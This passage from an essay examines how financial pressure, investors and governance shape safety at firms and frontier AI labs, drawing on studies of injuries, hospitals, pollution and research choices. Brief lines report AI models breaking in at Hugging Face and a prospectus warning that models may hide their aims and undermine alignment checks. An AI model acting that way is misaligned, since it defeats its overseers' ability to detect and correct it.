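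Profitable firms may differ from unprofitable ones in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from events that changed a firm's finances for unrelated reasons. Cohn and Wardlaw first studied ordinary differences in debt, using injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, a typical difference, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries were not linked to debt in later years, so they probably did not cause it. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time.

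They then looked at three events that increased or reduced some firms' cash. The table shows their estimates of how a typical change in annual cash flow, 14.6% of a firm's assets, affects injuries.

| Event | Firms affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday, which cut the tax on profits brought home from 35% to 5.25% | Firms with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Firms with foreign profits may differ in unseen ways |
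| Credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Firms with large debts about to fall due | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 firms affected |

Each comparison is open to doubt, but their weaknesses differ, so all three are unlikely to have produced the same false result. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that an injury costs the firm itself almost $100,000. If so, firms short of cash are cutting safety work even though they will pay for many of the consequences. That fits postponement better than the judgment-proof problem, because a large company can easily pay for a worker's sprained back.

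Filer and Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, as one might expect if Jensen was right that debt disciplines managers. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. Direct pressure from lenders seems to reduce safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that workplaces became more dangerous when firms broke the conditions of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs.

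### Harm to patients and neighbours

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators began testing whether large banks could survive another one, and the tested banks became more cautious about lending to risky borrowers such as hospitals. *Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2024) compared hospitals that had borrowed from tested banks with other hospitals. Regulators chose which banks to test by size, so a hospital's loss of credit had little to do with how well it treated its patients.

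In the 2022 version of the paper, which covers 2010 to 2016, affected hospitals paid between 0.63 and 0.75 percentage points more interest on new loans, and the loans were 36% smaller. The hospitals made up for this by treating 2.35 more patients per bed each year, or about 367 more per hospital, but the number of doctors treating each type of condition did not rise. Profit margins went up by 1.2 percentage points.

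Deaths from pneumonia, counted up to 30 days after discharge, rose by 9.6%, or about 859 more deaths a year across all the affected hospitals (1.7 per hospital). The share of pneumonia patients who died also rose, so larger patient numbers don't fully explain the increase. More patients had to return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and staff more often failed to give the right treatment in time. Deaths from heart failure did not rise significantly, though hospitals reported less data on them. The effects were stronger at hospitals that had little cash or relied heavily on bank loans.

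These hospitals gave the same doctors more work, which was enough to make care worse even if no safety programme was cancelled. An AI lab that needed more revenue could likewise give its safety team more work by releasing more products without adding safety staff, and its published safety budget would show no cut.

Pollution resembles AI risk in another way, because much of the harm falls on people who neither work for the firm nor buy from it. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied releases of toxic chemicals by US public companies. They used three events that made it easier for firms to raise money: the 2004 tax holiday; a rise in the value of firms' property, which gave them more to borrow against; and flows of money into mutual funds, which temporarily raised the prices of the shares the funds held and made it easier for those firms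 to sell new ones. In their summary of the work, which covers 1990 to 2014, they report that easier finance reduced toxic releases by 8% to 18%, with an average of about 14%.

The firms saved little compared with the harm they did. Xu and Kim estimate that firms short of money cut their spending on pollution control by 14%, or $7.14 million a year for an average firm. Using an official estimate that each dollar cut costs the public $60, they put the public's loss at $428 million. The $60 comes from an assessment of the whole Clean Air Act, so it may overstate the harm from a modest cut, but even at $6 the public would lose more than the firm saved.

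Firms reduced their spending where regulation was looser but kept it up in areas with poor air quality, where breaking the rules brings heavy penalties. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, responded much more to a shortage of money than large ones did. Rose found a similar result for small airlines, and weaker oversight is a plausible explanation in both cases.

### When financial pressure does no harm

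Financial pressure doesn't always make firms less safe. US electricity companies whose prices were set by regulators sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers, so these reactors lost the protection of regulated prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the ones that weren't sold. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, and they also generated more electricity.

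A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner whose income comes from selling power has a strong incentive to prevent the faults that cause emergency shutdowns. Hausman's measures of safety included these shutdowns, fires, and serious enforcement action by the regulator. In a summary for LSE (2014), she describes her estimates as noisy because such events are rare.

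The improvement may have been small or nonexistent. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. They found much smaller effects, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Still, neither study suggests that market pressure made the plants less safe. The sales changed what owners gained from running a plant well, which is different from leaving them short of money, and both groups of plants remained under safety regulation.

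Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% that results were above or below the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An airline just short of its target can reach it with a small saving on safety, while one far below can't and one far above doesn't need to. Madsen doubts that managers make this choice consciously.

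This is hard to reconcile with gambling near failure, which predicts that the worst-performing airlines have the most accidents. It is easier to reconcile with Rose's results, because she estimated a straight-line relationship between profits and accidents, which can't show a peak in the middle, and she measured an airline's profitability rather than its distance from its target. If Madsen is right, a rich firm with an ambitious target may be under as much pressure to cut corners as a poor firm with a modest one.

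Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines as world metal prices rose and fell. Higher prices brought in more money but led to substantially more injuries and safety violations. When metal is expensive, an hour spent on safety instead of digging costs the mine more in lost sales. Increases in cash flow reduced injuries when they came without a rise in the value of the mine's output.

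Frontier labs have recently received large amounts of new money during a boom in demand, and their safety experiments compete with customers for chips. The mining results suggest that the money makes a lab safer and the boom makes it less safe, although the boom had the larger effect at the mines.

### How far this applies to AI labs

All these studies rely on harm that researchers can count. Even with 726 yearly records from 35 airlines, Rose could not measure the effect of profits precisely. There are only a few frontier labs, and none has caused a catastrophe. Researchers could count lesser failures, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, but a lab might get better at preventing those while neglecting rarer, larger dangers.

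These industries also have established regulators. Money seems to affect safety most where oversight is weakest, so a shortage might do more damage at a lab, where the rules are newer and less settled, than at a large airline. But regulation also sets a safety minimum for firms with plenty of money, and without that minimum a rich lab could spend everything it raises on speed.

Airlines and factories mostly know how to prevent accidents, through measures such as better maintenance and machine guards, so more money can quickly make them safer. Some of a lab's safety work is similar, including monitoring its agents, testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Evidence from airlines and factories applies best to this work. It is a weaker guide to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, because nobody knows which methods will work or how much they will cost.

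Money can also make a lab's product more dangerous, because a lab with more cash trains a more capable model, whereas an airline might buy newer and safer aircraft. Suppose new funding lets a lab cut the risk from any given model by 12%, about the largest effect in Cohn and Wardlaw's table. If the money also pays for a model that is 1.5 times as risky, overall risk rises by 32%.

The studies mostly compare firms that are short of money with firms that have enough. They give good reason to expect a lab in financial trouble to cut safety, but much less evidence that a lab with enough money would become safer with ten times as much. They are therefore more relevant to OpenAI than to Anthropic, where chips are scarcer than cash.

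## What investors ask for in return

Even a lab that can raise all the money it needs may have to accept conditions from investors. They may ask for a board seat, a different legal structure or a date by which they can sell their shares. They can also influence a lab without asking for anything, if its managers expect to need more money from them later.

### The employees who wanted Altman back

OpenAI's early structure gave investors little power. A nonprofit board controlled the business, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times what they put in, and the company advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

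OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Investors then began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Almost all the employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's compute, promised them all jobs.

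Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left, and people from government and the technology industry replaced them. The share sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, an employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price could sell it for about $2.8 million. If OpenAI had collapsed, the stake might have been worth nothing.

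The chapter calls employees and suppliers who own a lot of a company's shares "superstakeholders". A salaried employee or a supplier who is owed money usually wants the company to be stable, but shares give both a reason to accept more risk for more profit. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also stop the work. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders, but engineers and a cloud company overruled it.

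The evidence that employees could overrule the board is strong, but the evidence that they did so for the money is much weaker. The chapter's account of their motives is openly speculative. They may have admired Altman, distrusted a board that had explained little, or believed the company would fail without him. It is also unclear whether the board dismissed him over safety.

### SoftBank's deadline

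In spring 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced in writing that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. It said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's profit cap was one reason investors wanted a change. An investment with a 1% chance of returning a thousand times its cost is worth ten times its cost on average. If a cap limits the return to a hundred times, the investment is worth only what it cost. Removing the cap makes OpenAI more attractive to investors, but it also gives them more to gain from an unlikely, enormous success. Venture investors already favour risky strategies because they hope one or two great successes will pay for many failures.

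OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of the money by the end of December. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, and it no longer capped investors' returns. OpenAI had proposed that the nonprofit give up control, but dropped the plan after public objections and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26% of the shares.

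Investors got the ordinary shares they wanted, but the attorneys general also won safety terms in the same negotiation. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

SoftBank published its condition that OpenAI restructure by a deadline, but the effect of that condition is uncertain because OpenAI was already planning to restructure and wanted money from other investors too. The deadline probably affected the timing more than the decision itself. Nobody has shown that the new structure has made OpenAI's models more or less safe.

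### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a message leaked to WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei had often warned that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments, and he acknowledged that the investment could enrich dictators. But he thought the Gulf could supply $100 billion or more, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

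The memo did not describe any demand from the Gulf investors. Amodei wanted money without giving up control over the company, and said Anthropic should hold firm if investors asked for more. He still worried that the prospect of later investment would give them some influence. A lab that expects an investor to put in another $5 billion next year has a reason to avoid offending that investor now, regardless of the contract's terms.

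Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. The memo is good evidence of why Amodei changed his policy, since he wrote it for colleagues and not for the public. There is no public evidence that Gulf investors have affected a safety decision at Anthropic. The effect of competition is clearer. Amodei accepted money he had reservations about because he believed Anthropic would lose its place in the race if it refused.

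### OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In an interview Fortune released the same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year. He said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend), and that he was happy to do it "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

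Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company needed to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listed company's shareholders could respond to a costly pause by selling at once, while private investors would have fewer ways to react.

The trouble with this explanation is that the delay came first:

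| Date | What OpenAI's leaders said or journalists reported |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*) |
| June 2026 | OpenAI might wait until 2027, with Altman holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*) |
| August 2026 | Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*) |
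| September 2026 | Altman ruled out 2026 because of safety |

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the date stayed the same across three explanations for the delay, though she adds that this doesn't make the latest one untrue. The delay began as a dispute over price, so safety can't have been the original reason. Safety concerns could have led Altman to rule out an earlier listing, which Friar had left open, but they could have changed little else.

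Altman had other reasons to cite safety. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Market conditions were also poor. SpaceX's shares had risen and then quickly fallen after it listed, according to Ma, and the war with Iran was unsettling markets.

Staying private did not free OpenAI from its investors, who had put in more than $180 billion and were still waiting for a chance to sell (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Shares in SoftBank, one of those investors, fell as much as 13% in June on news that the IPO might be delayed. Friar told staff that the March funding round gave OpenAI flexibility over when to list. Plenty of money can therefore help a lab refuse terms it dislikes, but only while the money lasts. By the autumn, OpenAI was asking private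 investors for more.

### What listing does to research and safety

Altman's argument assumes that a listing changes how a company behaves. Shai Bernstein tested whether it changes a company's research in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He studied US firms that filed to list between 1985 and 2003, some of which later withdrew and stayed private. Comparing the firms that listed with those that withdrew could mislead, because the firms that withdrew might have had worse prospects. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to estimate the effect of listing. A falling market makes a firm more likely to withdraw, but has little to do with the quality of that firm's research.

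Firms that went public kept producing patents at about the same rate, but the new patents received roughly 40% fewer citations than they would have if the firms had stayed private. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less influential work. The firms did less original work themselves, but they hired new inventors and bought more technology from other companies.

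The fall in quality was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers with more protection from shareholders had less need to change course. Anthropic splits the two jobs between Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, but they are siblings. Citations measure how much other inventors use a patent, so Bernstein's results are only indirect evidence about safety research, much of which never leads to a patent.

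In *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021), Erik Gilje and Michael Wittry used accident and output records from US coal mines to compare safety at the same mines under private and listed owners. This removes the effect of fixed differences between mines, such as geology. Safety got substantially worse under listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that private owners had been spending too much on safety.

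A study of the opposite change supports the same conclusion. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injuries fell after private equity firms took listed companies private. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier work linked to more injuries, so either leaving the stock market or better management must have more than offset that effect.

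A stock market listing also raises cash, but for a lab like Anthropic, which already had plenty, pressure from public shareholders is probably the bigger change. How much that pressure affects managers depends on who can remove them.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under a structure that gives buyers very little control. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its prospectus.

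| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
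| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have at most about 5% of the votes on general matters and no say over the trust's directors. The founders would outvote even an investor who bought every Class A share.

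This protects Anthropic from what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. A bidder might offer a high price for a company, planning to raise profits by abandoning its safety rules. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan may still sell, because one person's decision won't affect the outcome. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this may drop the rules themselves to keep the share price up. Nobody can take over Anthropic in this way without the founders' consent.

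The trust has less power than its majority suggests. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public benefit duty. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares nonetheless closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Investors were clearly willing to accept the structure, but the rise doesn't show whether they would have paid even more for shares with real voting power.

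### Safety as a cost and a selling point

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk warnings take up about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages. One warning is that a badly aligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it, because models now do a growing part of Anthropic's research, including safety research. Models have also become better at hiding their aims, and the company warns that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

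According to the filing, the whole insurance industry might also be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. That weakens compulsory insurance as a remedy, because insurers may be unable to sell the cover the law requires.

Anthropic's amended filing also presents its safety commitments as a business risk. The company told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could drive away customers. The company had refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon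 named the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September, a month after a lower court largely sided with Anthropic.

Daniela Amodei argued at a WIRED event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. This is plausible for a company that sells mostly to businesses. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts, for example, has good reason to pay more for one that rarely makes mistakes or leaks data.

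But the Pentagon was a customer, and it did want fewer restrictions. Business customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harms that would fall mostly on other people. If a safer model costs a lab $300 million more to develop and brings in $400 million of extra profit before that cost is counted, profit alone is reason enough to develop it. Investors can take reassurance from the argument about that kind of safety work, but it doesn't show what the company will do when the extra profit is only $100 million.

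Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company can claim a great mission while sounding like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, instead criticizes the prospectus for counting harms only where they might cost Anthropic money. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it is unsurprising that this one leaves out other people's losses. Its warnings also protect the company from claims that it misled shareholders, but don't oblige it to reduce any of the risks.

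### Whether anything binds the company

Critics argue that Anthropic's structure lets its leaders put safety first but doesn't require them to. People harmed by a public benefit corporation can't sue its directors for neglecting them. Only shareholders can, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Delaware's courts defer to directors who made a decision carefully and without a conflict of interest. Anthropic concedes part of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It says it added the trust because the legal form lets directors balance public interests against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

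The trust has a similar weakness. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and when the Harvard chapter appeared, two had left without being replaced. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and groups of large, long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Shareholders might sue trustees who hurt profits, but have little reason to sue those who let the company do something profitable and unsafe.

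The reply is that a company can take costly precautions only if its owners can't punish it for them. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that they wanted a structure that committed the company to safety while still allowing profits for investors. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and lost $5 billion in profit, its shareholders couldn't vote out the board, as shareholders of an ordinary company could. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because courts defer to directors who sacrifice profit just as they do to directors who neglect safety.

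Both sides are right about the law. The structure lets Anthropic hold back, but it is weaker evidence that the company will, because the choice rests mostly with seven founders, who could equally use their protection to move faster than shareholders would like.

Even founders with secure control of their lab need outside capital. Suppose a lab worth $1.4 trillion raises $50 billion by selling new shares. The buyers get about 3.4% of the company. If investors dislike the lab's caution and value it 20% lower, they get 4.3%, so existing owners give up less than one additional percentage point. If the lab needs $500 billion, the same discount raises the buyers' stake from 26% to 31%. A lab that needs little new capital can therefore act against investors' wishes much more freely than one that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. Special voting shares also don't protect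 founders against employees who threaten to leave or suppliers who control the chips, as OpenAI's board discovered.

Financial terms can also reward safety. The Harvard chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares, with the number of shares depending on whether the company meets safety goals over three years. Someone would have to judge whether it had met them, and a danger might not appear until long after the three years ended. Another option is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. A lab that borrowed $10 billion this way at 2% interest instead of 7% would save $500 million a year for as long as it kept to its mission. If it abandoned the mission, the new shares would reduce the value of existing shares.

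The main obstacle is finding enough lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of safety. A lab that needed a few hundred million dollars might find them, but one with commitments as large as Anthropic's almost certainly would not.

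## How funding changes which research gets done

The amount of money available affects which experiments a lab runs, even though investors rarely choose them. A team with money to spare can try ideas it would otherwise have to skip. Economists have studied this effect in large companies, start-ups and drug firms, and mostly find that easier access to funding leads to more unusual projects. None of these studies measured whether the projects were safe.

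### Spare money and unusual projects

In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal.

Their explanation is that slack encourages experiments but weakens discipline over them. For example, managers may have less time for each project as the number grows. If each project lowers every project's chance of success by five percentage points from a starting point of 100%, a department with five projects can expect 3.75 successes, one with ten can expect five, and one with fifteen can expect only 3.75 again.

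Nobody knows where this peak would be for an AI lab, or whether any lab has passed it. The peak may not matter in practice. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* found that for US firms' profits and sales growth, most such turning points were outside the range of slack that firms had. Profits and sales growth measure performance, not innovation, but the same problem could affect any study that fits a curve to slack.

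Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, give stronger evidence that money itself changes which projects get chosen. They followed 12,285 US start-ups that got their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and compared those funded in busy quarters, when investors backed many new firms, with those funded in quiet ones. About 35% of start-ups failed if their first funding came in a fairly busy quarter, against 20% in a fairly quiet one. But among firms that later listed their shares, those first funded in the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day of listing (the median listed firm was worth $151 million). Firms funded in busy quarters also produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

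Investors had more failures in booms but also bigger successes, which suggests that they took larger risks rather than simply becoming careless. The same investors behaved differently in busy and quiet periods, so an influx of newcomers can't fully explain the pattern. Only the experienced investors clearly got bigger successes along with the extra failures.

Risky new technologies might still be what attracts money in a boom, so the funding could be a result of the risky projects rather than their cause. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked at how much money buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so venture funds tend to receive more money when buyout funds do, whatever new technologies are available. The effect on risk-taking was larger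 when they used only the variation in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. This result assumes that buyout fundraising does not itself predict riskier technologies two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also explain why fear of future funding shortages discourages unusual projects. Investors normally pay for such a project in stages, so that they can stop if early results are bad. If they fear that later money won't be available, they have to provide more at the start, and lose some of their freedom to stop. The hypothetical projects below each cost 10 to test and another 90 to finish.

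| Project | Chance of passing the test | Return if finished | Average gain if investors can stop after the test | Average gain if they must pay 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 10% | 500 | 31 | −50 |
| Conventional | 80% | 130 | 22 | 4 |

An unusual research project is a better choice than a conventional one only when capital is easy to raise. A frontier lab's compute commitments have a mixed effect on this choice because they fix spending in advance but still let the lab stop a failed experiment and give its chips to another.

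Established companies can behave in the same way. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) measured the novelty of new drugs by how much of their chemical structure they shared with earlier ones. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their structure with an existing candidate. A typical increase in novelty made a drug 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents were about 10% more valuable. Drug firms were apparently passing up good projects because of the risk.

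Krieger and colleagues then studied how firms used a windfall. Medicare Part D, a US programme that extended prescription drug coverage for older people, was worth most to firms whose drugs for the elderly still had many years of patent protection. Firms that gained more from it developed more novel drugs, but hardly any more close copies. By their estimates, a 10% rise in research spending went with 10% to 16% more novel drugs and at most 3% more copies. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, which suggests that the cash mattered, not just the larger market for treating the elderly.

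Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla studied the same programme in *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation* and found little evidence that it led to scientifically novel research. They counted a project as novel only if nobody had used its scientific approach before. They also studied the response to higher demand, whereas Krieger and colleagues tried to separate the effect of cash from that of demand. Both findings could be right if a bigger market attracts firms to proven methods while spare cash lets them take risks. Demand and cash have grown together at frontier labs, so the drug studies don't clearly predict what the labs will do.

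The windfall also had no effect on firms that already held a lot of cash. The study is therefore more relevant to a lab worried about its next funding round than to Anthropic, which would probably not become more adventurous with another $50 billion.

### Customers, training runs and experiments

A lab uses compute to serve customers, train large models, try out new ideas and study safety. How it divides compute between customers and research depends partly on where it gets its money. Epoch AI's figures imply that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research compute for every dollar on compute for customers. MiniMax spent about $3.70 in the first nine months of the year, and Z.ai about $20 in the first half. The two Chinese labs had little revenue and relied mainly on investors' money, so few customers were competing with their researchers for chips. A commercially successful lab has more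 to spend on research, but it also has to justify using chips for research when they could be serving customers.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research and that senior staff had left as a result. Researchers had to apply to executives for compute, and some who worked on things other than language models felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, had left in January, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, rejected the account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute.

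These accounts are compatible. Research can get most of the compute while a growing part of it goes to improving the language models behind ChatGPT, and "foundational" is loose enough to cover that work. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by project, which would settle the matter. OpenAI raised $122 billion shortly after the dispute, so competition for ChatGPT's users is a more likely cause of any shift than a shortage of money.

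### Why large budgets favour scaling

The best-known way to turn money into better AI is to train larger models on more data. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, the company recalls that some of its founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. They guessed that the total budget for training compute might matter more than anything else. Several of them later helped to work out scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute. In a simple version, a model's error *L* depends on compute *C*:

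*L* = *kC*<sup>−*α*</sup>

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that *α* was about 0.05 for language models. At that value, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction takes ten times as much again. These are small reductions for so much compute, but a small fall in error can bring large gains in what a model can do.

A lab can forecast the result of scaling before it spends the money, so a manager can show investors a curve and say roughly what another $10 billion will achieve. A manager can't make that forecast for a new idea. If a lab tries ten ideas that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 35%. Managers who have to show progress before the next funding round may well prefer the predictable improvement, even if the new ideas are worth more on average.

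A very rich lab could reduce this risk by trying a hundred ideas, since they would be very unlikely to all fail. But a lab can buy chips more easily than it can hire researchers with a hundred good ideas. Scaling needs relatively few people per dollar spent, so it is an obvious use of funding when a lab receives money faster than it can hire.

### DeepSeek and the value of scarcity

Others argue the opposite, that scarcity makes labs inventive, and usually cite the Chinese lab DeepSeek. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. It trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia sold in China because US rules barred it from selling its best chips there. To compensate, DeepSeek designed the model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are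 active for any one piece of text, did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them.

The $5.6 million figure covers 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. It leaves out the cost of staff, earlier research and failed experiments, so it doesn't show that a poorly funded lab could have done the same.

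DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and didn't have to please outside investors or sell a product quickly. He said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. DeepSeek was therefore short of compute but under little financial pressure, which makes it more like Anthropic in late 2026 than like a start-up running out of cash.

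It is also uncertain how much the shortage contributed. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was about what the existing trend predicted, because American labs had also been making training cheaper. He was arguing for export controls at the time and runs a rival company, but his general point is sound, because rich labs have a strong reason to work on efficiency. A technique that cuts the compute needed for a given result by 20% saves $20 million for a lab that spends $100 million on compute, and $2 billion for one that spends $10 billion. The rich lab will probably use the saving to train a better model.

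DeepSeek's work is good evidence that a chip shortage affects which efficiency problems a lab works on, since well-funded American labs didn't need to get so much out of the H800. It is weak evidence that the industry as a whole would innovate more with less money.

Efficiency may become more important even for labs with abundant capital. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Labs have expanded faster than the world's compute supply by taking a larger share of it. If a lab with 12% triples its compute every year while the world's total doubles, its share passes 40% after three years. It can't keep up that pace for long. Once its share stops growing, more money would mostly raise the price of chips, and better methods would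 be the main way to get more out of them.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, tried to use investors' money to avoid product pressure altogether. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. SSI planned to release no products before reaching that goal, so that short-term commercial demands would not distract its researchers.

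Investors were willing to pay for this. SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026 without earning any revenue, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). That was more than $200 million for each of the 33 people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn, though LinkedIn is an imperfect count of staff. It seems unlikely that a lab with no product and a secret research plan could have raised so much in a cold market. SSI is close to an extreme case of the pattern Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found.

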